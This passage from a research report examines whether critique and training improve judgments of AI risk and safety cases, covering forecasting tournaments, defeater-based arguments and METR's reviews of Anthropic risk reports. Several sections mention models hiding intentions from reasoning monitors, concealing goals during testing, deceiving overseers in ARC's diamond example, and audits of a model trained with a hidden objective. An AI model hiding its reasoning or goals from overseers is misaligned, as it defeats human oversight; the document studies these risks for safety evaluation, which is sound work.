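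The table shows their average Brier scores. Chang and colleagues used the original version of the score, which runs from 0 to 2 and gives double the usual figure for yes-or-no questions.

| Season | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12, probability training | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2011–12, scenario training | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2012–13 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
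| 2014–15 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

Trained forecasters outperformed untrained ones at both the beginning and the end of every season. Chang and colleagues also cite earlier analyses of the tournament by Mellers and colleagues (2014) and Moore and colleagues (2016). These found that training reduced overconfidence and improved both calibration and resolution, so it did more than shift forecasts uniformly.

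The forecasters had advantages that safety reviewers lack. They knew accuracy was the goal, and they could see their scores and rankings throughout the season. The analysis also left out anyone who attempted 30 questions or fewer, so the groups may have been less comparable than they were at the start. Some of the benefit may also have come from extra effort. In the third season, trained forecasters made an average of 4.27 forecasts per question, compared with 1.90 for the others, and statistical tests suggest that forecasting more often explained part of their greater accuracy. A safety reviewer could revisit her estimates more often without any training.

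It is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from considering alternatives. The probability training also covered averaging, statistical models and comparison classes (how often similar events have happened before), among other subjects. The scenario training was closer to structured self-critique. Forecasters learned to question their views, challenge their assumptions, and imagine the best and worst cases. They did about as well as the probability group, but they also learned to make probabilities add up correctly, identify the main causes of an event and avoid overcorrecting. The team merged the two courses from the second season onwards.

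In the fourth season, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used to explain a forecast. Forecasts explained using comparison classes had an average Brier score of 0.17, compared with 0.37 for those with no box ticked and 0.63 for those explained using "other perspectives". Forecasters decided when to use each principle and may have looked for other perspectives mainly on difficult questions, so these scores don't show that doing so makes forecasts worse. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to assign some forecasters at random to learn that principle alone.

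### Trials in education

Most debiasing courses probably do less than the best-known examples suggest. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) found 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. The average benefit in the 41 trials whose results could be combined was 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen trained student would do better than a randomly chosen untrained one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if training did nothing.

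Even this average may overstate the benefit. Swaryandini and colleagues rated every trial as having an unclear or high risk of bias in its methods, and they found some risk of publication bias. They conclude that teaching can reduce bias on the tasks it targets, but that nobody has yet shown whether it changes real decisions. Researchers in this field also rarely test people again after more than two weeks, so the average is probably weak evidence of how long the benefit lasts.

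The results for overconfidence are more encouraging. *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, a post about the review by members of its team, reports that overconfidence responded well to training with good feedback, while confirmation bias proved almost impossible to shift. The finding on confirmation bias conflicts with the results of Morewedge and colleagues and Sellier and colleagues. This may be partly because those studies used a game with personal feedback, and the review found that games worked better than lectures.

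A longer course might have more lasting effects. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning* (Bishop et al., 2026) compared college critical thinking classes with other philosophy classes among 397 students. The critical thinking classes reduced four biases by more than 0.8 standard deviations, and the benefit lasted at least 16 months. The four included inferring causation from correlation and the sunk cost fallacy, but not overconfidence.

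### The cost for a small review team

Suppose a team has five reviewers who each assess 20 safety arguments a year. If a request for objections adds 15 minutes to each assessment, the team spends an extra 25 hours a year. In total, the five reviewers would spend five hours on training like the Good Judgment Project's one-hour session, or 15 to 20 hours on a course like the one the Canadian analysts took. Training takes less of the reviewers' time, especially if its benefit lasts for more than a year.

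But these courses use trivia or world events, and the benefit may not carry over to safety arguments. A course on safety arguments would need practice examples with known answers. If an expert took half a day to write each one, 20 examples would take ten working days, which is a lot for a team that does 100 assessments a year. A prompt takes almost no time to write, and a new reviewer can use it on her first day. Reviewers don't need to remember a course to use it, but after a few months they may start to fill it in without much thought, which a one-session experiment can't detect.

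A small team should probably start with a prompt and train on work it already does. Before each test of a model, reviewers could write down the probability that it will pass, then compare these with the results once they have a few dozen. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's results suggest that reviewers will learn the most from the first comparison. The tests should include some whose results seem easy to predict, so that reviewers don't simply learn to lower every number. The team could check the reviewers' calibration again three months later, using predictions they made before they knew anyone would score them, and arrange more practice if the improvement has faded.

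## Structured disagreement about AI risk

Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project found out within months whether they were right, but a forecast that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 gets no such feedback. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue that forecasting tournaments are badly suited to such questions because feedback on accuracy is slow and good near-term proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find. The Forecasting Research Institute has instead run two studies in which people who disagreed about AI risk stated probabilities, criticized each other's reasoning and could then revise their estimates. Satisfying informed opponents should be harder than filling in a self-critique box on a form.

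### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, or superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts up to about two years ahead. They made and discussed forecasts in four stages. Since nobody could score their forecasts for 2100, the organizers offered bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and accurately predicting other participants' forecasts.

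Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. After four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

Karger and colleagues find this puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for evidence to support their existing views. They point out that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, when a mistake would soon have embarrassed them. These people also overestimated how worried others were. These patterns fit a biased search, but someone who sincerely believes the danger is decades away would also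 make extreme forecasts only about the long run.

The format may have been partly to blame. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalls waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details of the question by then. Another doubts that written comment threads were adequate and wanted to set up calls. A third commenter notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

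The same discussion covers a separate survey of the public, in which estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower when the question asked for odds (such as 1 in 1,000) instead of a percentage. This is a reason to be wary of very small probabilities. Superforecasters and experts are probably less sensitive to the wording, but nobody in the discussion could say by how much.

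### A longer argument between fewer people

The Institute tried to fix some of these problems in its second study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It ran in April and May 2023 with 22 people. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended some of this group.

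Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each person had a call with someone from the other side. On these calls, they had to summarise each other's views before looking for questions that might resolve their disagreement.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The table shows the answers.

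| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' estimates hardly changed, and their mean and median moved in opposite directions. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but little of this can be attributed to the debate. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and politicians and the public were starting to take an interest in AI risk. Three of the six said the policy response had made them less worried. The study also had no comparison group that made the same forecasts two months apart without debating, so it is hard to say whether the debate had any effect.

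The two sides disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was, not only about whether a few people would survive one. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, compared with 1% for the median sceptic.

### Looking for cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind. The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. The organisers chose 33 for quick forecasts of about ten minutes each, in which people estimated the probability that the event would happen and the existential risk if it did. Four questions got more careful forecasts of about an hour each.

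The best question for reducing disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a pair they call Blake and Yael, whose result was the median among all 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

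| | Chance of a yes | Risk now | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

Blake and Yael start 22.7 percentage points apart. A yes would widen the gap to about 30.3 points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake only slightly more. A no would narrow it to 19.2. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two forecasts into a 22% chance of a yes and calculate that the answer would remove 5.35% of the disagreement in expectation. A plain weighted average of the two gaps gives 21.7 points, a reduction of about 4.5%. The two percentages seem to differ because Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic measure.

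Even this modest figure depends on whose forecast of the crux is right. If the chance of a yes is 15%, as Blake thinks, the expected gap falls to 20.9 points. If it is 31.5%, as Yael thinks, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. Someone with consistent beliefs can't expect new evidence to move them in a particular direction, because they should already have moved. Yael's estimates of 30.5% after a yes and 19.4% after a no, weighted by Yael's own chances of each answer, average 22.9%, which is what Yael believes now. The gap can therefore be expected to shrink only if one of them is wrong about the chance of a yes.

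The same rule limits how far a sceptic can expect their estimate to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or higher. The median sceptic said that a yes on the METR question would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but gave a yes only a 1% chance. Sceptics were therefore willing in principle to change their minds about AI risk, but thought the evidence that would change them was very unlikely to appear.

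People may also be poor judges of what would change their minds. One question asked participants how their estimate of existential risk would change if, by 2030, AI had caused two separate events that killed large and growing numbers of people. In a ten-minute forecast, the median concerned participant said it would rise to 37%. After about an hour on a version of the same question, the median was 17%, lower than their original estimate. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants also often said that particular policies would make little difference to their estimates, but some then lowered those estimates because governments had become more interested.

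A safety team could still borrow the method. When reviewers write down their predictions before a test, they could also write down what they would conclude from each possible result. If no result would change a reviewer's estimate, the test isn't worth running for that reviewer's benefit. The change of mind over the mass-casualty question suggests giving reviewers more than ten minutes to do this.

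### What small updates can mean

A reviewer who barely changes an estimate after hearing a strong objection may be stubborn. There are some signs of this in the adversarial collaboration. Each group's most informative question due by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning superforecasters for the sceptics and well-known alignment researchers for the concerned. The median sceptic wouldn't change their own estimate at all if most of five listed alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk. Of all the questions due by 2030, the one about alignment researchers would be expected to widen the disagreement most, because only the concerned group would respond.

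Rosenberg and colleagues suggest, more charitably, that people treat a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign of good new evidence. That is sensible, but it means the same objection may carry less weight when it comes from the other camp. An organisation that brings in an outside critic should probably choose one whose judgment its reviewers already respect.

Small updates are also the right response to arguments that people have already taken into account. The sceptics had taken part in the tournament and read a series of essays on why AI might be dangerous. By the end of the collaboration, each side could list the other's main arguments well. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against misunderstanding in their summary and strong evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems more accurate, because people can repeat an argument without seeing why anyone finds it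 convincing, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood their arguments.

Most of the remaining disagreement was about the longer-term future, which questions resolving by 2030 could not settle. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. When the organisers asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a lasting fall in human wellbeing, the medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. The sceptics generally expected large changes to take a long time, while the concerned put more trust in theoretical arguments with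 several steps. Two months of discussion is unlikely to change these habits of thought, and it would be unfair to call either simply a failure of self-critique.

### Agreement and accuracy

If the two groups had agreed on an intermediate estimate, the study would have looked like a success, but the new estimate might have been less accurate than one of the originals. For example, the tournament's median superforecaster expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. A compromise on 2032 or 2033 would have improved the superforecasters' estimate and worsened the experts', and it would still have been at least seven years too late.

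Compromise between forecasters often works better than this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers. The median of all the forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasters by about one standard deviation. Taking the median, like averaging two estimates by the same person, helps most when errors fall on both sides of the truth. On AI progress, most people erred on the same side. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what happened.

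| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition maths problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Maths Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were less surprised by AI progress, but they also expected fast change in climate technology, which made their forecasts there less accurate. They predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither did better than simple forecasts that assumed no change or a continuation of current trends, partly because many questions were about rare or slow-moving events.

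The more accurate forecasters did not agree about long-term risk, so other people can't simply adopt their view. The correlations between accuracy on the short-run questions and estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero. The next large set of questions will have answers in 2030, but even then it won't be obvious how well accuracy about 2030 predicts accuracy about 2100.

### Expecting too little progress

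More recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

Some of the evidence comes from LEAP, a panel on which the Forecasting Research Institute collects predictions about AI from experts, superforecasters and the public. Todd joined it in August 2025 and predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. This was higher than most forecasts, but models had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers were asked when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems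 in mathematics, and their median answer was about 2054. Todd put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Many of these errors may have the same cause. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration in AI progress would last, and it did. The errors are therefore weaker evidence of a general bias than they would be if they were independent. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss, and some were about right. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now.

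Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which forecasters did better. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They underestimated scores by about 13 points on OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, and 20 points on Cybench, which tests hacking skills.

Even so, this record is a problem for any critique that mainly encourages caution. Suppose a colleague had asked Todd in August 2025 for reasons to doubt the 32% forecast. The obvious reasons were that people often exaggerate AI progress and that fast trends tend to slow down. If Todd had lowered the forecast to 25% in response, the error would have grown from 62 points to 69. Moving towards the panel's average would also have increased the error. A reviewer could instead ask why a number might be too low as well as why it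 might be too high, although Koriat and colleagues found no clear benefit from asking for one reason on each side.

Raising every forecast is not the answer either, because it would have made forecasters' errors on the climate questions worse. A team that scored its own forecasts would see which way it tends to err, and Todd's experience suggests that this can work quickly. Todd had identified two mistakes by the end of 2025, and the forecasts were more accurate after that.

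People can also badly underestimate how fast AI will improve without having to change their minds about whether it will be catastrophic. One possible crux was whether AI would solve novel maths problems by 2030. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 10%. But the median sceptic said that such a success would barely change their estimate of existential risk, and the median concerned participant would have become slightly less worried.

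Forecasting AI risk in general is even less like judging a particular safety proposal. Whether someone puts existential risk at 20% or 0.1%, they might be right to accept a strong argument that one model is safe to release and to reject a weak one. The errors in forecasting AI progress matter most for arguments that a system is safe because it lacks some dangerous ability. If reviewers expect that ability to arrive later than it does, they will keep trusting the argument after it stops being true.

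## Reviews of safety cases and alignment proposals

Some safety engineers write objections into the safety case themselves, next to the claims they challenge, and then try to answer each one. They call such an objection a defeater, a recorded reason why a claim may be false or the evidence may not support it. Alignment researchers and AI developers invite criticism in other ways, including prize contests and reviews by outside organisations. Some of this criticism has led authors to correct mistakes, but hardly anyone has checked whether it makes people's confidence more accurate.

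### Ruling out doubts

Eliminative argumentation gives a reviewer a way to raise her estimate as well as lower it, while a list of objections mostly gives her reasons to lower it. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein proposed the underlying idea in *Eliminative Induction* because engineers had no agreed way to explain how much confidence a safety case deserves. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) describes confidence as the absence of doubt. Engineers identify as many sources of doubt as they can and become more confident as they eliminate them.

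Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring software will detect if a new model sabotages the company's code. Its evidence is that the monitor caught 95 of 100 sabotage attempts in a test. A rebutting defeater is a reason why the claim is false, such as a type of file the monitor never reads. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as a bug that made the scoring program count crashes as catches. An undercutting defeater is a reason why the evidence, even if correct, doesn't support the claim. For example, an older and weaker model may have written the 100 attempts.

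A reviewer gives the claim a 70% chance of being true. She divides the other 30% among the ways it could be false: 5% for the scoring bug, 15% for attempts that were too easy and 10% for everything else. The developer then checks the 100 results by hand and finds no bug. That removes 5 points of doubt, so the chance that the claim is true becomes 70/95, or 74%. If the developer also repeats the test with attempts written by the new model, and the monitor still catches nearly all of them, the chance becomes 70/80, or 87.5%. If the monitor catches only half of them, the reviewer should lower her estimate steeply. (The arithmetic assumes that the possibilities don't overlap and that each check would certainly have exposed the problem.)

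The same objection can therefore raise confidence in a sound argument and lower it in a flawed one, as a selective critique must. A team gets this improvement only if it investigates the defeaters it records.

The share of defeaters eliminated doesn't show how serious the remaining ones are. A team that has eliminated three out of four could add 20 trivial ones, dismiss them all and report 23 out of 24, with the serious one still open. A team also can't eliminate defeaters that nobody has thought of, so in the example, no test of the two listed problems could raise the reviewer's confidence above 87.5%.

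BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes how the software company asks its engineers to argue that a system is unsafe, so that confirmation bias helps them find problems. This is a company's account of its own practice. Arguing one side may also sway the engineers' own judgment, as it did in the experiment with news headlines.

In *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, Viger, Joyce and colleagues (2025) applied eliminative argumentation to the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, from damage by its own beams. Three engineers and a doctoral student spent about 92 days building an argument with 506 parts from public documents. One claim was that a large graphite block would safely absorb a beam. A defeater, or reason to doubt this claim, was that a very concentrated beam could overheat the block. Part of the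 answer was a rule against starting an experiment while the block might be too hot. CERN's experts confirmed all the doubts the team had found that were not already in the documents, and added only a handful of their own.

Viger and colleagues conclude that the method has high precision and recall, meaning few of the doubts were spurious and few were missing. The evidence is better for precision than for recall. The experts were reading a finished list, which may have made it harder to think of other doubts, and no second team looked for problems without using defeaters. The three engineers also worked for a company that specialises in such arguments and had already audited parts of the system. Even a valid doubt may not be a real danger, since the experts could agree that a problem was worth raising while knowing that CERN had dealt with it.

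### Errors in real safety cases

To tell whether defeaters help, researchers would need to know how many errors reviewers find without them. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) provides a little evidence. Two reviewers independently looked for faulty reasoning in three real safety cases, which covered flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe, storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay, and managing all of Europe's airspace as one system. The reviewers then agreed on which of their objections were valid. The overlap in the table was calculated from their totals.

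| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft separation | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| All three | 27 | 26 | 8 | 45 |

Each reviewer missed about 40% of the errors on the final list. Reviewer A stopped marking one type of error that kept recurring in the first safety case, but this doesn't explain the disagreement, since the reviewers overlapped on only 4 of the 29 errors of other types.

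The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many errors both reviewers missed. Reviewer B found 8 of Reviewer A's 27 errors, or about 30%. If B was equally likely to find any other error, B's 26 errors were also about 30% of the total, which would then be about 88. Without the recurring error, the same calculation gives about 60, compared with the 29 they found. Either way, they may have missed about half. These estimates are very uncertain because the overlap is small, and they are more likely to be too low than too high because two people tend to notice the same obvious errors and miss the same subtle ones.

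Greenwell and colleagues judged the reasoning, not the safety of the aircraft or the waste store. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, so a reviewer who finds a fallacy still has to decide how much it matters.

Greenwell and colleagues used their findings to draw up a list of 33 fallacies for reviewers. One is arguing from ignorance, such as claiming that a system has no other hazards because nobody has evidence of any. They don't count this as a fallacy if somebody has searched thoroughly for it. The strength of a developer's statement that it found no sign of dangerous behaviour therefore depends on how well it searched. Greenwell and colleagues also planned controlled trials to test whether the list made students and engineers more accurate, but the paper doesn't include results from them.

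The closest thing to such a trial is a set of controlled experiments on software inspection, in which students and professional developers searched documents for faults. Those who followed a detailed scenario directing them to particular kinds of fault found more than those who used a general checklist. The checklist was no better than having no special method, and meetings to pool the results brought no net gain. If safety reviews work similarly, "Check whether the test attacks came from a model as capable as this one" would be a better instruction than "Check the quality of the evidence".

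### Counterexamples and critique contests

Alignment researchers often have to judge training methods that nobody has built yet. At the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, one person proposes a method and another looks for a counterexample, which is a plausible way the method could fail. The first person then changes the method to address it, and they continue until they can't find another counterexample or they give up on the approach.

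ARC's best-known problem is eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report truthfully what it knows. In ARC's example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, so a person watching the screen thinks the diamond is still there, but the AI knows it is gone. An obvious solution is to train the AI to answer questions in situations where people know the truth. The counterexample is that the AI might instead learn to say what a person watching the screen would believe. These answers would match honest ones throughout training and differ only when someone had fooled the person.

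In early 2022, ARC held a contest for solutions and judged them largely by whether they escaped the counterexamples it already knew. This standard suits ARC's aim of finding a method that works even in the worst case, because one plausible failure is enough to reject a proposal. It is less suitable for a safety case, because a particular model can pose little risk despite a plausible way for it to fail, if that failure is unlikely enough. ARC did not measure whether looking for counterexamples made anyone's confidence more accurate. A proposal may also have no known counterexamples because few people have looked for them.

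AI-Plans, a website for criticism of alignment proposals, has held contests for critiques. In one from December 2023, judges scored anonymised critiques of several published methods. One entry critiqued using a weaker model to train a stronger one. Three judges gave it 9, 7 and 4 out of 10 for accuracy, and a fourth gave it an overall rating of 2. The judge who gave it 4 thought it was far too pessimistic, while the one who gave it 2 thought it was superficial and missed the most important problems. The contest measured how good the critiques seemed to experts, who disagreed widely, but not whether reading them helped anyone judge the methods.

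### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed several reports in which the AI developer Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the risk from the models' misaligned actions was very low but not fully negligible.

An earlier version of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR calls an issue significant if it casts meaningful doubt on a claim but doesn't affect the main conclusion. Some of the issues in the final version were new, so it omitted more than 11 of the original 23.

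The most valuable change came after METR asked how much pressure Anthropic's training had put on the models' written reasoning. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out, and people who read its reasoning will see nothing wrong. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that this might not be true and revised parts of its report.

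METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined the case for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic revised the report in response, and METR removed two significant and six minor issues from its list. But METR's review of the revised version rated only one claim higher than before, the claim that Anthropic's training methods were unlikely to give a model dangerous goals. METR was still uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide such goals during testing. The number of issues removed is a poor measure of how much a review helped, because an issue can disappear when the authors reword a sentence as well as when they find better evidence.

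METR itself initially accepted one of Anthropic's errors. Anthropic had surveyed 16 employees on whether Opus 4.6, with some improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported that none of them thought so. Five had originally answered that this was likely or already possible. Anthropic contacted these five to clarify their answers, and METR wrote that all five had then changed them. METR later learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, as it explains in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

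Anthropic's follow-up was a kind of critique, but only for people whose answers suggested a higher risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, although it received only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, asking only these people to reconsider could only reduce the number of answers that suggested a higher risk. If some of the other 11 had also misunderstood the question, Anthropic would not have found out.

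The survey would have been weak evidence even with a correct count. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", which meant a chance of less than 50%, so 15 people who each saw a 40% chance would have produced the same result as 15 who each saw a 1% chance. METR recommends adding an option for less than 1% or letting people give any percentage.

METR decided that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate but that its conclusion was right. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It was reassured by its own tests of Opus 4.6 and by the lack of credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research, even though it had by then been public for months. Using all the available evidence makes sense, but a reviewer working before the release would not have had the public record. A review form should therefore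 have separate questions about whether the evidence supports the conclusion and whether the conclusion is true, because a single probability could be an answer to either.

METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in each of these reviews. The reviews produced corrections and clearer arguments, but neither organisation published a numerical estimate of the risk before and after the criticism. "Very low but not negligible" could mean 1% or 1 in 10,000, so nobody can tell whether the process made either organisation better calibrated.

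METR also depended on Anthropic's cooperation. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the 2026 reviews but didn't. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that could request an outside review of the company's August 2026 report had not done so. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have employee-like access and that the company could not veto their reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors, including METR.

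### When the critic is wrong

Critics also make mistakes. *ReviewScore* (2025), a study of reviews from AI conferences, found that 15.2% of the weaknesses reviewers listed were based on false premises. If each weakness independently had this chance of being mistaken, 56% of reviews with five weaknesses would contain at least one mistake. The real figure is probably lower, because careless reviewers are likely to make several mistakes each. The 15.2% also leaves out weaknesses that have true premises but are trivial, which readers should ignore too.

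Replies from the authors can correct some of these mistakes. METR withdrew three minor objections to the first Opus 4.6 report after Anthropic privately gave it more information. One reviewer in the study by Greenwell and colleagues also withdrew an objection after discussing it with the other. A review form could therefore ask for a third probability after the authors have replied. If a reviewer's estimate falls from 85% to 60% after the critique and returns to 85% after the reply, the critique produced no lasting change, but a form that stopped at the second estimate would record a large and apparently careful correction.

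### Substitutes for an answer key

To score reviewers, researchers need to know which arguments are sound. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that developers often lack a stable ground truth even for the tests within a safety case, so they compare the system with an existing one or rely on substitutes such as expert consensus. Marking a whole safety case right or wrong is even harder, because a model that has done no harm might be safe or might not yet have had a good opportunity to do harm.

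One solution is for researchers to take arguments that experts consider sound and plant an error in half of them. They then know which flaws reviewers should find, and can use the unaltered arguments to check whether reviewers also reject good ones. But the originals may already contain errors. If these are as common as Greenwell and colleagues found, a reviewer could be marked wrong for spotting a real flaw that nobody planted. Planting only subtle flaws would also cause the same problem as trick questions in a quiz.

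Researchers can also hide the flaw in a model, so that they know what an audit should find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a hidden objective, partly on fake documents about invented biases, and auditors then tried to discover it. However, METR thinks success in such exercises is weak evidence that Anthropic would catch subtler misalignment, because the behaviour was broad, common, easy to trigger and surprising. A test of confidence would also need some models without a hidden flaw.

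Expert ratings are easier to collect, and they can cover real arguments. But as the AI-Plans contest showed, experts disagree. Errors in their verdicts also make a useful procedure look less useful. Suppose the experts are wrong about 20% of arguments, at random. A reviewer who is right 60% of the time will agree with them 56% of the time (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2), and one who is right 70% of the time will agree with them 62% of the time. A real improvement of 10 points will look like one of 6. The problem is worse if experts and reviewers share mistaken assumptions, because the reviewers' errors will then be counted as correct answers.

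Finally, researchers can score reviewers' judgments of smaller claims within a safety argument that later turn out to be true or false. For example, reviewers could have estimated the probability that Anthropic's statements about pressure on its models' reasoning and about its employee survey would each hold up under closer examination. METR has asked Anthropic for more predictions that tests could prove wrong, such as which long tasks a model can complete, and these would give reviewers more claims to judge. But a reviewer who judges every part correctly can still misjudge the whole argument. In the study by Greenwell and colleagues, both reviewers objected to an argument that treated the airspace as safe because each region was safe. The argument left out what happens when controllers in one region hand an aircraft over to those in the next.

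### How many reviewers a test would need

Suppose researchers plant flaws in some arguments and randomly assign reviewers to use a critique or not. If the critique raises the share of correct verdicts from 60% to 70%, the researchers need about 356 independent judgments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level.

Judgments by the same reviewer are not independent, because some reviewers judge arguments better than others. The intraclass correlation measures how similar one reviewer's judgments are, with 0 meaning no more similar than judgments by different reviewers. If it is 0.1 and each reviewer judges ten arguments, the researchers have to multiply the number of judgments by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.9. Each group then needs about 676 judgments, or 68 reviewers, for a total of 136 reviewers in the experiment.

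Giving each reviewer more arguments to judge has a limited effect on the number of reviewers needed. With 40 arguments each, the researchers would still need 44 reviewers per group, and adding more arguments could never reduce that number below 36. It would be more efficient for everyone to judge five arguments with the critique and five without it, which would need only about 65 reviewers in total if the critique helped everyone equally. Reviewers who have practised writing objections may keep thinking of them when judging without the critique, so each reviewer should probably judge the arguments without the critique first. Some reviewers would then need to judge all ten without it, to show how much people improve through practice alone.

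If the researchers relied on experts who were wrong 20% of the time, they would have to detect a difference of 6 points instead of 10, which would take about 1,054 independent judgments per group instead of 356. A team of five reviewers who each assess 20 arguments a year produces 100 judgments, worth only about 34 independent ones, so it has no realistic chance of testing its own procedure this way. Several organisations would have to pool their records, or researchers would have to use a more sensitive measure than right or wrong, such as the Brier score.

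These calculations also ignore differences between arguments. If all the reviewers judge the same ten arguments, a critique could seem to work because it happens to draw attention to the flaws in three of them. Researchers could avoid this by writing 100 arguments and giving each reviewer a random ten, but at half a day per argument, writing them would take an expert 50 working days.

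## Language models as critics

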